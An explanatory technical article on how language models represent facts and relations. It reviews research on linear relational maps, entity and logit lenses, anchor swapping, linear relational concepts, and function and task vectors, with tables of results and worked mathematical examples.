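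The correlation held up under several controls. It was 0.76 after controlling for how many subjects share each object, 0.76 after controlling for how common the answer tokens are, and 0.78 after controlling for both. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people, gave values between 0.70 and 0.80. But with only 28 relations, two can change the result considerably. The correlation would have been 0.42 if the researchers had kept the spurious 100% scores for presidents' birth and election years, though they were justified in correcting them.

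OLMo 3 7B was the main model in the study and also had the highest correlation of the seven. The logit lens, which uses no Jacobian, is a useful comparison:

| Model | Entity lens (contrastive) | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

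In Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-J, the logit lens predicted faithfulness at least as well as the entity lens, so the more elaborate entity lens isn't always worth the extra effort. This result is consistent with the salience explanation, because the logit lens also measures how strongly a vector points to an answer.

The results for some models also depend on the prompt. With the original wording, the correlation for Qwen3 8B was 0.34. The researchers noticed that the model's vectors were unusually large when the subject came first in the text, and starting the prompt with a line break raised the correlation to 0.66. Other wordings gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The researchers added the line break for four of the seven models.

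The plain lens also has the same form as the subject term $Ws$ of an LRE, but with Jacobians from a different prompt. A relation could therefore do well on both measures because averaged derivatives approximate the model well for that type of subject, whether or not the answer is salient.

A check that involves no derivatives is therefore useful. Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each subject, starting from "{} is best known for" and from a request for facts, and recorded how often it mentioned the right object. It named the country for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries and the mother for 10% of people. Over 14 relations, these rates had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens put the right object in its top five. Their rank correlation with faithfulness, calculated from the study's published figures, is about 0.70 for the same relations. The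 main exceptions are largest cities, which the model mentioned for only 21% of countries although the map is 92% faithful, and constellations, which it mentioned often although the map is poor.

Salience predicts which relations have good maps much better than it predicts which facts a map gets right. Within a relation, the correlation between the answer's rank under the lens and its rank under the LRE had a median of only 0.24, and for people's universities it was −0.40. If the maps worked simply because they pick up salient answers, the more salient facts in a relation should be easier. Rohweder and colleagues blame the weak results on flaws in the dataset, including ambiguous names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit a Brazilian rabbi called Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled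 machine tools.

### Few possible answers and shared first tokens

A map's score also depends on how many answers it has to choose between. Object cardinality, the mean number of subjects that share each object, was 1 for capitals and 189 for the continents of landmarks. When cardinality is high, a map can do well with little information about the subject. In the dataset, a map that always answered "Antarctica" would be right for 74% of the landmarks with a continent, so Merullo and colleagues left the landmark-continent relation out.

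Cardinality was only weakly correlated with faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B (0.36, which could be chance), but it is more useful for explaining the entity lens's errors. Maps for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark were 29 and 24 points more faithful than the lens predicted. Names are not chiefly known for their gender, but the relation has only two possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs were 38, 30 and 26 points less faithful than predicted. Each of these relations has hundreds of possible answers, and almost every subject has a different one.

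Low cardinality alone can't make a map fail, though, because capitals and CEOs both have a cardinality of about 1 and only capitals have a good map. The 24 capitals in the dataset are all frequent and fairly salient, so the available comparisons don't separate the effect of the number of answers from the other explanations.

University names are an example of how scoring the first token can make a map appear to succeed. This relation has a low cardinality of 1.3, but its map was 26 points more faithful than the lens had predicted. OLMo 3 7B's top token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that output "University" for everybody would therefore match the model 59% of the time, which is the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues report. The score is no evidence that the map does more than this, though it may.

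In six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share their first token with another object. The share is 45% for universities, 58% for fathers and 61% for mothers. Still, the maps for parents score only 7%, presumably because no first name is common enough to be a good guess. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring the complete answer instead of only the first token. That would remove the inflated scores but require a different kind of test, since an LRE predicts only one token.

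### Many attributes in one vector

Frequency, salience and the number of answers are hard to separate in natural text, but researchers can control them in artificial data. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Shauli Ravfogel and his coauthors trained one-layer transformers from scratch on random facts about 4,096 subjects. The facts covered up to 16 relations, each of which paired every subject with its own object from a set of 4,096. They then fitted a linear readout for each relation and tested it on subjects not used in the fitting. Once the vectors were large enough for the model to learn the facts, the readouts were nearly perfect. Having thousands of possible answers, each correct for only one subject, therefore does not prevent a linear map from working. Unlike real facts about companies, however, these random facts all followed the same simple pattern, and by design none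 was more prominent than another.

The paper's theory explains how a map can work for a new subject when the facts are random. Suppose each object has its own vector, with entries of 1 and −1. A subject's vector can then consist of the vectors of all its objects, one after another:

$$s = (v_{\text{capital}},\; v_{\text{language}},\; v_{\text{currency}},\; \dots)$$

Suppose a country's vector stores its capital in the first block of entries and the objects of other relations in separate blocks. The operator for "capital of" is then a matrix that copies the first block and ignores the rest. The same matrix works for any country whose vector has this layout. The objects can also overlap in the same entries, as long as a linear map can still separate them.

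This arrangement doesn't take much space. The construction has $6R\log_2 N + 1$ entries for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 entries, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96. The trained models needed at most 128 entries.

The model still has to pick the right block, and here it needs a nonlinear step. In the construction, the MLP layer computes a number $c$ for each block, which is 0 for the relation in the prompt and at least 2 for every other relation. It then replaces each entry $v$ of the block with

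$$\text{ReLU}(v - c) - \text{ReLU}(-v - c).$$

If $c = 0$, the result is $v$, so the block is unchanged. If $c$ is 2 or more, both terms are zero because $v$ is either 1 or −1, so the block disappears. Adding up the blocks leaves only the requested object. For a fixed relation, the whole computation is linear on these vectors, although the MLP layer is nonlinear.

The trained models seem to work in a similar way. The researchers froze everything except the subject vectors, invented new random facts and used the linear readouts to write them into the vectors. Without further training, the frozen MLP layer got a substantial share of the new facts right, which it couldn't have done if it had only stored the old ones. The errors also fitted the theory when the vectors were too small. With 48-entry vectors, a model got 59% of the facts right, and in 84% of its errors it gave an object for the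 right subject but the wrong relation.

A second set of models shows that knowing facts doesn't require linearity. The researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values, so only the other weights could store facts. These models could still learn every fact, but they needed vectors of at least 512 entries for 16 relations, and linear readouts from the subject vectors did no better than chance. Something similar might explain how OLMo recalls the constellations of rare stars without a good map, but this is only a guess, because a large language model can also build linear structure in its middle layers.

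The researchers looked for such structure in real models by training affine probes on five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Each probe was trained to map the subject's hidden state to the unembedding vector for the first token of the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary for 65% of test-set facts about people and 40% of those about films. On a separate dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the probes for three of the models averaged 53–55% accuracy, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85% for languages spoken, but only 30–35% for places of birth in the two Llama models.

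The probes did best in the later layers, which fits the evidence for enrichment. But they already had some success on the initial embeddings, so part of the signal may come from the names themselves, since a person's name is often a good clue to the language they speak. The probes also don't show that any of these models select attributes as the small transformers do, because the researchers ran no interventions on these models.

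The theory shows how many relations can be linear at once, but not why some fail. It treats all relations alike and leaves out frequency and the links between related facts, as the paper acknowledges. When space in the vector is short, training might give a larger share of it to frequent or salient attributes, which would connect the theory to the other explanations.

### Whether the model's predictions determine linearity

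Two networks can make identical predictions with different internal vectors, so a linear map in one of them might be an accident of how that network arranges its vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, a relation is linear either in every model that makes the same predictions or in none of them.

The simplest case shows why. Let $f(x)$ be a model's final vector after the text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the unembedding vector of token $y$, so that the token's score is $f(x) \cdot g(y)$. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace $f(x)$ with $A f(x)$ and $g(y)$ with $(A^{-1})^\top g(y)$. The vectors change, but every score stays the same because the two matrices cancel. Now suppose that a relation is linear in the original model. If $xq$ is the text $x$ followed by a question $q$, this means that

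$$f(xq) = L f(x) + d$$

for some matrix $L$ and vector $d$ that don't depend on $x$. Multiplying both sides by $A$ gives

$$A f(xq) = (A L A^{-1})\, A f(x) + A d,$$

so the relation is also linear in the new model, with $ALA^{-1}$ as its matrix. No change of this kind can create or destroy a linear relation.

Earlier work showed that these are the only possible changes when both models have vectors of the same size that use every dimension. Marconato and colleagues drop both requirements. Suppose a model's vectors have three entries but the unembedding doesn't use the third. Another model could have anything in that entry, including a complicated nonlinear function of the text, without affecting its predictions. The proof therefore compares only the parts of the vectors that influence the predictions. Those parts must still be related by an invertible matrix, even if one model has larger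 vectors than the other.

This makes it less likely that linear relations are an arbitrary product of one training run. But the theorem requires identical probabilities for every possible text, which separately trained models never have exactly. It also concerns final-layer vectors, whereas the best map for capitals in GPT-J starts from layer 3. Two models could reach the same predictions through different computations in earlier layers, so the theorem does not establish that they would share the maps that Hernandez and colleagues found.

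## Whether the maps encode relations or read off properties

The map for "capital of" sends France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, but it may contain little that is specific to capitals, since a map that returned the most prominent city linked to a country would do the same. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have applied maps to the subjects of other relations and built new maps from parts of old ones.

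### One relation's map on another relation's subjects

Christ and colleagues took the 47 relations in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. This gives a table of scores,

$$F_{jl} = \text{share of subjects of relation } l \text{ for which the map of relation } j \text{ gives the right object.}$$

If every map were specific to its relation, only the diagonal entries (where $j = l$) would be high. Most of the GPT-J table fits this pattern, but several off-diagonal scores exceed 0.7, and some of the higher scores form blocks among relations whose answers are the same kind of thing.

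To examine the blocks more closely, Christ and colleagues assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. Relations whose objects are countries, such as the country of a landmark or of a dish, formed one block, and relations between opposites formed another. Scores between blocks with nothing in common were zero. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country" or "gender", and don't encode distinct relations.

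Some blocks are weaker evidence than others. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a characteristic all score around 0.65 on one another's subjects. But these relations have only two possible objects, so a map that always gave the more common one would score at least 0.5. Another block contains relations such as the manufacturer of a computer chip and the mathematician a theorem honours. The answer is often part of the subject's name, so a map that copies its input will do well on all of them. Some expected blocks did not appear. Relations about age had nothing in common, and the gender relations split into two groups, one for roles like occupations and one for the names of particular people.

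The country block is better evidence because there are many countries to choose from, but it doesn't show that a map can't distinguish relations. Dishes and landmarks are different things, so one map can serve both relations without giving the same subject two answers. A subject with two different answers of the same kind is a harder case. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, so a map that read off "city" would get either her birthplace or her workplace wrong.

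### Forty-seven maps in one small network

If the maps overlap, it should be possible to store them together in less space. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Stacked together, the matrices form an order-3 tensor, a block of numbers with one axis for the subject's entries, one for the object's entries and one for the relation. Christ and colleagues replaced this tensor with a tensor network, which builds the large block out of several much smaller ones.

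In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for relation $r$ is

$$W_r = P_o \Big( \sum_k c_k(r)\, T_k \Big) P_s^\top, \qquad c(r) = P_r^\top v_r.$$

$P_s^\top$ first reduces the subject's 4,096 entries to perhaps 100. A weighted sum of a few small matrices $T_k$, which all relations share, then acts on the result, and $P_o$ expands it back to 4,096 entries. Only the weights $c_k(r)$ depend on the relation. They come from a vector $v_r$ that represents the relation and is computed from its name or prompt. With 100 entries each for subjects and objects and six small matrices, the network has $4{,}096 \times (100 + 100 + 6) + 100 \times 100 \times 6 \approx 0.9$ million parameters. Appending a constant 1 to the subject's vector provides the constant term.

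The researchers trained the network from scratch on the true facts rather than compressing the Jacobian maps. They kept the language model fixed and adjusted the network to raise the probability of the right object's first token. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored well above the 41% that Christ and colleagues got from Jacobian maps, and they also did better than low-rank maps trained separately for each relation. Passing $v_r$ through an extra nonlinear network made the results worse, so a linear mixture was enough.

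The comparison with the Jacobian maps favours the network, which learned from the right answers, while each Jacobian map came from eight examples. The comparison also appears to score the network on its own training pairs. The paper calls the network's score faithfulness, but like the 41%, it measures agreement with the true object. GPT-J gets only about half of the pairs in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset right, so a perfect copy of GPT-J would score poorly on the new measure, and a network that memorized facts GPT-J doesn't know would score well.

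Results on new subjects are more informative, and they are modest. When Christ and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs, the network did at least as well in 34 of the 47 relations as a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object. On the larger set it averaged 42% against the baseline's 30%, but did worse than the baseline in 22 of the 79 relations. Much of what fits into the small network may therefore be individual facts.

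Shared properties also can't fully explain why the maps compress so well. The original 47 relations have little in common, as the nearly diagonal table of scores shows, yet the shared network beat the separate low-rank maps on them. Unrelated relations may use the same limited set of directions in the subject vectors, so the network would need to store those directions only once.

### Relations the network has never seen

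Because the network computes $W_r$ from a vector for the relation, it can also produce a map for a relation that was not in its training data. Christ and colleagues tested this by holding out 20 of the 79 relations. The network beat the most-common-object baseline on 15 of them and beat the Jacobian maps on 12. But they found that it produced good maps only for relations so close to one it had trained on that the two maps were practically interchangeable, so it could reuse an existing map.

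Arithmetic turned out very differently. The researchers made 50 relations of the form "number plus 6" or "number minus 3", applied them to whole numbers up to about 200, and again held back a quarter of the relations. Averaged over three random splits, the network's accuracy was 99% on the relations it had trained on and 96% on the unseen ones. (Their dataset also includes multiplication and division, but these experiments did not.)

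Reusing an old map can't produce this result, because the maps for "plus 6" and "plus 7" give a different answer for every subject, even though they take the same subjects and return the same kind of object. The network must have used information in the relation vectors about the numbers 6 and 7. When the researchers replaced those vectors with random ones, the network could still memorize its training pairs but did far worse on unseen pairs.

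So affine maps can distinguish relations much more finely than "property extractor" suggests, at least when the relations form an orderly series and a network learns the maps from correct answers. Factual relations may lack such an order, since no relation lies between "capital of" and "currency of" the way "plus 6" lies between "plus 5" and "plus 7". This experiment also doesn't test whether the language model uses anything similar for its own arithmetic.

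### Swapping the anchors

An affine map has two parts that could distinguish one relation from another: the subject term $\beta W s$ and the anchor $b$. Applying a whole map to new subjects uses both parts together. Rohweder and colleagues separated them in OLMo 3 7B by combining the anchor of one relation with the subject term of another.

They used the same 22 countries as in their test of the map for capitals. The capital isn't the largest city in any of these countries, so a correct answer to one question is wrong for the other. For Australia, the right answers are Canberra and Sydney. They also used 24 athletes, with one relation for the athlete's sport and another for the position they play. The table shows how many answers were right for each combination. "Known for" means the plain entity lens, whose prompt mentions no relation.

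| Source of the subject term | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) | Position (of 24) | Sport (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relation itself | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| The other relation in the pair | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| "Known for" | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Currency prompt | 6 | 5 | – | – |
| None (anchor alone) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| "Known for", wrong subject | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The capital anchor produced 12 correct capitals with the subject term for largest cities, as many as with its own subject term. The anchor alone produced none. So the subject term seems to supply the information about Australian cities in the vector for Australia, and the anchor determines whether the answer is a capital.

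The anchor contains no information about Australia, but it can still favour Canberra over Sydney if it raises the scores of all national capitals and the subject term has already brought both cities near the top. Being a national capital is a property of the city itself, and Sydney lacks it. On this reading, "capital of" splits into a link to the country and the property of being a capital, which resembles how subject heads and relation heads combine in the work of Chughtai and colleagues. It also fits Wang's finding that a hidden state at the last position can express the relation alone.

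The matrix still depends partly on the relation, though. The swap reduced the largest-city map's correct answers from 12 to 8, and the subject term from the currency prompt preserved only half of the correct capitals. The exact tie for capitals was also partly luck. When Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test with 500 anchors estimated from other countries, the map averaged 10.7 correct capitals with its own subject term and 9.7 with the borrowed one.

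The experiment covers only two pairs of relations. Both relations in a pair need the same subjects and reasonably good maps, and few other pairs in the dataset qualified. The map for currencies was right for only one country in ten, and the maps for mothers and fathers almost never work. Both remaining pairs are also easy for an anchor. Sports and positions are different kinds of word, and an athlete's position often determines the sport. The unmodified map gets only 12 of 22 countries right, and with so few countries, a difference of one or two answers means little. Rohweder and colleagues also chose $\beta = 3$ after looking at an earlier version of the test that included the same athletes and some of the same countries.

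Arithmetic might look like a case in which the matrix has to change with the relation, but the anchor can be enough there too. Suppose the vector for the number $n$ is $(n, 1)$ and the readout vector for the answer $t$ is $(2t, -t^2)$. If the matrix is the identity and the anchor for "plus $r$" is $(r, 0)$, the score of $t$ is

$$2t(n + r) - t^2 = (n+r)^2 - (t - n - r)^2,$$

which is highest when $t = n + r$. One matrix can therefore serve every addition and subtraction, with a different anchor for each.

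The days of the week show where this stops working. Let $a(d, t)$ be the amount that the subject term for day $d$ adds to the score of day $t$, and let $b(t)$ be the amount from the anchor. To answer "the day after" correctly, a map needs

$$a(d, d+1) + b(d+1) > a(d, d-1) + b(d-1)$$

for every day $d$. If we add up all seven inequalities, the anchor cancels, because each day is once the day after and once the day before. What remains is that $a(d, d+1)$ must be larger in total than $a(d, d-1)$. A map for "the day before" needs the opposite, whatever its anchor is. The two relations can't share a matrix, so at least one matrix must contain something specific to its relation. Anchor-swapping on pairs like this would be a much stricter test than capitals and largest cities.

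### One direction per object

If a map mostly reads off properties, a list of directions, one for each property, might be able to replace it. For the relation between cities and countries, the list would include a direction for "located in France" and another for "located in Japan". *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) introduces a way to compute such directions by inverting the map.

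They first estimate an affine map from subjects to objects with the Jacobian method. Then they take the vector $o$ that the model produces for an object such as France and calculate which subject vector would lead to it:

$$v_{\text{France}} \propto \operatorname{mean}\big[W^\dagger (o - b)\big]$$

Here $W^\dagger$ is again the low-rank pseudoinverse, with 192 read-write pairs in the main experiment. The mean is over the training examples whose object is France, and the result is scaled to length 1. Chanin and colleagues call this direction a linear relational concept. To classify a new city, they compute the inner product of its vector with each country's direction and choose the country with the largest result.

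The method doesn't need the map's output to predict a token, so Chanin and colleagues could take the object's vector from an earlier layer and average it over all the tokens in the object's name. This avoids the problem of objects that share a first token. They compared their directions with those of a linear support vector machine (a standard trained classifier) and with a simple average of the subject vectors for each object. For Llama 2 7B, the average scores over relations were:

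| Method | Classification accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81% | 78% |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token only | 74% | 78% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% |
| Average of subject vectors | 70% | 55% |

To steer the model, they subtract the direction for the original object from the subject's vector and add the direction for the new one. Moving London from England to France means adding

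$$0.075\, \|s\|\, (v_{\text{France}} - v_{\text{England}})$$

at every layer. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. This is an easier target than the one Hernandez and colleagues set, where the new object had to be the model's top token, so the scores can't be compared directly.

Most of the gain in classification came from using an earlier layer for the object. With the final layer, the inverted map was barely more accurate than the support vector machine, though it still steered better. In GPT-J, steering also clearly improved, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. For the subject, earlier layers were better for steering and later ones for classification.

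A direction can also work without representing the intended relation. Chanin and colleagues point out that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. A direction for "father is Clint Eastwood" might therefore detect only the surname.

### What a list of directions leaves out

A short calculation shows how far an operator reduces to a list of features. Let $u_t$ be the readout vector for token $t$. Apart from the final normalization, the score that an affine map gives to $t$ is

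$$u_t \cdot (Ws + b) = (W^\top u_t) \cdot s + u_t \cdot b.$$

Each possible answer has its own direction in the space of subject vectors, $W^\top u_t$, and its own fixed score offset, which comes from the anchor. If only the highest-scoring token matters, the operator is equivalent to a set of linear feature detectors, one for each token. Swapping anchors changes the offsets but not the detectors. For Australia, the detectors for both Canberra and Sydney respond, and the offsets determine which scores higher.

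(The directions that Chanin and colleagues use are slightly different. Both $W^\top u_t$ and $W^\dagger(o-b)$ combine the matrix's read directions, but the transpose gives the strongest ones the most weight, while the inverse divides by their strengths.)

The example with three countries shows what this list leaves out. The matrix there was $W = f_1 e_1^\top + f_2 e_2^\top + f_3 e_3^\top$, where $e_1$ stands for France and $f_1$ for Paris, which is also the readout vector for the token "Paris". The direction for "capital is Paris" is then

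$$W^\top f_1 = e_1,$$

which is just the vector for France. The directions for the other two capitals are the vectors for Spain and Japan. A list of these three directions is a list of countries and contains nothing about capitals. All the information about the relation is in the pairing of each country with a city, and each detector needs its label ("Paris") to preserve that pairing. For continents, the direction for Europe is $e_1 + e_2$, which picks out what France and Spain share, so the reduction to a property looks much more natural.

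Chanin and colleagues had to leave one-to-one relations such as "capital of" out of their tests. Each direction requires at least one training example with its object, and a capital has only one country, so no unseen country would be left for testing. An operator estimated from eight countries, however, can give the capital of a ninth, even though that capital was in none of the examples. In effect, the operator contains a rule for generating directions, including ones missing from the list of those already computed.

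One of their experiments supports this view. They estimated each map from a single example and used it to compute a direction for an object. Classification accuracy was 69% when the example had a different object (for instance, when a map estimated from a city in Costa Rica was used to compute a direction for England), but only 31% when it had the same object. The Jacobian from one example evidently contains a lot of information about other objects.

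Chanin and colleagues don't know why the same object does so much worse, but the formula suggests a possible reason. If the map and the object vector come from the same single example, then $o - b = Ws$, and the inverse returns a filtered copy of that subject's vector. That copy would contain everything prominent about the one city, but nothing that distinguishes its country from others.

The distinction between relations and properties is also less sharp than it sounds. "Country", as Christ and colleagues use it, has a value that varies with the subject, rather than being a single feature that is present or absent. A map that reads off this property must therefore take the Eiffel Tower to France and sushi to Japan, so it is still an operator. Their results suggest that the operators are coarser than named relations, and that one operator may serve several such relations.

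Their table of scores could also fail to show what two maps have in common. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) builds on the work of Chanin and colleagues to study chains of categories, such as Japan within Eastern Asia within Asia. It fits separate linear maps for each level and each subject area. Each area tends to use its own low-dimensional part of the representation space, but the hierarchy is represented in a highly similar way across areas. A map for places could therefore fail completely on subjects from another area, even though the maps for both areas represent "belongs to" in much the same form.

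## Function vectors and task vectors

Researchers compute an LRE outside the model, for a relation they chose beforehand. A model has to infer the relation from its prompt, which may not name it. After "Japan: Tokyo, France: Paris, Peru:", a capable model answers "Lima", although the prompt doesn't contain the word "capital". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same.

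In 2023, several groups found that a single vector can reproduce most of the examples' effect. When they take this vector from a run on a prompt with examples and insert it into a run on "Peru:" alone, the model again tends to answer "Lima". The vector has thousands of times fewer entries than the matrix in an LRE and is unlikely to contain a table of countries and capitals, so most of the computation that maps a country to its capital must happen elsewhere in the model.

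### Replacing a hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use this procedure:

1. They write a prompt with a few examples and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. They run the model and save the residual stream vector at the last arrow, at some middle layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. They run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →". At layer $L$, they replace the vector at the arrow with the saved one.
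4. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model should answer "Yellow".

The dummy query matters because the early layers at the arrow can attend to the tokens before it. If the first prompt ended in "Corn →", the saved vector could already contain the answer. Leaving the examples out of the second run stops the later layers from attending to them directly.

The replacement also erases any information about "Corn" that had reached the arrow's position before layer $L$, so the later layers have to get it from the position of "Corn" itself. This fits the account of factual recall in which late attention heads retrieve the answer from the subject's position.

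Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, including letter and list manipulation, translation, word forms and facts such as capitals. They used seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, all old by current standards. The models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples when given the task vector, but reached only 10–20% with the query alone.

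In ordinary use, however, the examples stay in the prompt, and the later layers could rely on them instead of on the vector at the arrow. To test this, the researchers gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples asked for the last item of a list, the model gave the last item 95% of the time. With a "first item" vector inserted, it gave the first item 78% of the time. When the examples showed past tenses, a vector for gerunds ("going") made the model produce gerunds 95% of the time. The vector at the arrow therefore outweighs the examples when the two conflict.

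The vectors are also fairly stable. Fifty vectors for the same task, each from different examples and a different dummy query, formed a distinct cluster. Decoding a vector for capitals with the unembedding gave a top ten that included the tokens "capital", "cities" and "administrative" as well as "Paris", "Madrid" and "London".

### Adding the outputs of a few attention heads

A hidden state contains much besides information about the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the task information. They searched GPT-J's 448 attention heads for those that bring it to the last position.

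For each task $t$ and head $k$, they first average the head's output at the last position over many prompts with correct examples. Call this average $\bar a_k^t$. Next they run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "Japan: Paris, France: Lima, Peru:", which no longer demonstrate the relation. They replace the output of one head with its average and record how much the probability of the right answer rises:

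$$P\big(\text{Lima} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head } k \text{ set to } \bar a_k^t\big) - P\big(\text{Lima} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\big)$$

They average this effect over prompts and tasks and keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects, 10 in GPT-J and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The function vector for the task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_k^t$$

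The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last position, without overwriting anything, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

They built more than 40 tasks and reported most of their results on six of them: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives the average accuracy on these six.

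| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | Query alone | Query with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of in-context learning the vector recovers. The scores with shuffled examples start fairly high, probably because even wrong pairs show that the answer should be a capital or a French word. On 34 further tasks, in the harder setting where the model is given only the query, the vector brought accuracy to 46% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 2 70B.

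As a control, Todd and colleagues added the average hidden state from a layer of GPT-J instead of the sum of selected heads' outputs. Given the query alone, the model got only 10% right. Hendel and colleagues did much better with a hidden state, but they replaced the vector at the last position rather than adding to it. Adding leaves the model's original state in place, including whatever the model was about to predict.

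The vectors also work in ordinary sentences that don't resemble a list of examples. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym about 2% of the time without the antonym vector and 53% of the time with it. With the vector for capitals, the model continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam" instead of mentioning tulips and windmills.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

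If tasks are vectors, researchers can try arithmetic on them. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task returns the first item (Italy), another the capital of the first item (Rome), and another the last item (France). They computed

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

and tested whether GPT-J then answered "Paris". They compared the sum with a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task, and with ten examples in the prompt:

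| Apply to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| First letter, capitalized | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

In three of the eight cases, GPT-J did better with the sum than with the ten examples, which suggests that the examples had not been enough for it to identify the combined task. For past tenses and plurals, the model did well with examples, but neither vector recovered much of that ability. The sums also combine choosing an item with changing it. Todd and colleagues suggest that these two steps may use separate mechanisms, which would make them easier to combine than looking up two facts in a row, such as a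 landmark's country and then that country's capital.

### Vector arithmetic in the MLP layers

MLP layers can also produce such a vector. In another 2023 paper, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters name capital cities, uppercase words and form past tenses. They traced a key part of the process to one simple addition, usually by an MLP layer. When they moved that layer's output into another prompt, it triggered the same relation.

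In the notation for translations, adding a task vector is $s + b$ applied inside the network. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, plotted vectors from layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium and found that a country's vector plus the task vector came close to the vector for its capital. This seems to conflict with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that translations do worse than an LRE.

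The theory that Bu and colleagues propose shows how both can be true. In a simplified version, the country is $0.1a + b$ and its capital is $a + b$, where $a$ stands for "capital" and $b$ for what the country and its capital share. The vectors $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and have length 1. The wrong capital is $a - b$. Adding the task vector $a$ to the country gives

$$(0.1a + b) + a = 1.1a + b,$$

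which has an inner product of 2.1 with the right capital and 0.1 with the wrong one. The addition succeeds because the country's vector already contains $b$, its link to the particular city. In a real model, the earlier layers would have to supply that link, so the addition in a later MLP layer can be the last step of a lookup that is not itself a translation.

Bu and colleagues prove that a small transformer learns to do this when it trains on question-answer pairs whose wording includes the task. Training on bare word pairs instead leads it to memorize features of particular words. Their model allows only two answers per task, and they present it as an account of some one-token factual tasks, not of recall in general.

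### How one vector can trigger a whole mapping

The same function vector raises "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. To see how, let $h$ be the vector at the last position where researchers add $v$, let $s$ be the subject representation at its own position, and let $F(s, h)$ be the model's final vector. For a small $v$,

$$F(s, h + v) \approx F(s, h) + J(s)\,v,$$

where $J(s)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to $h$. (The Jacobian in an LRE contains derivatives with respect to $s$ instead.)

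If $J$ were the same for every subject, adding $v$ would shift the output by the same vector, $Jv$, for France as for Japan. This shift could favour capitals over other words, but it couldn't favour Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. The effect of adding $v$ can differ between subjects only if $J(s)$ depends on the subject.

A small model shows what this dependence can look like. Suppose

$$F(s, h) = h + (k_1 \cdot h)\, M_{\text{capital}}\, s + (k_2 \cdot h)\, M_{\text{language}}\, s,$$

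where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors and the two matrices belong to the model's weights. If $h$ has no component along $k_1$ or $k_2$, neither matrix affects the output. Adding $v = k_1$ changes the output by

$$J(s)\,v = k_1 + M_{\text{capital}}\, s.$$

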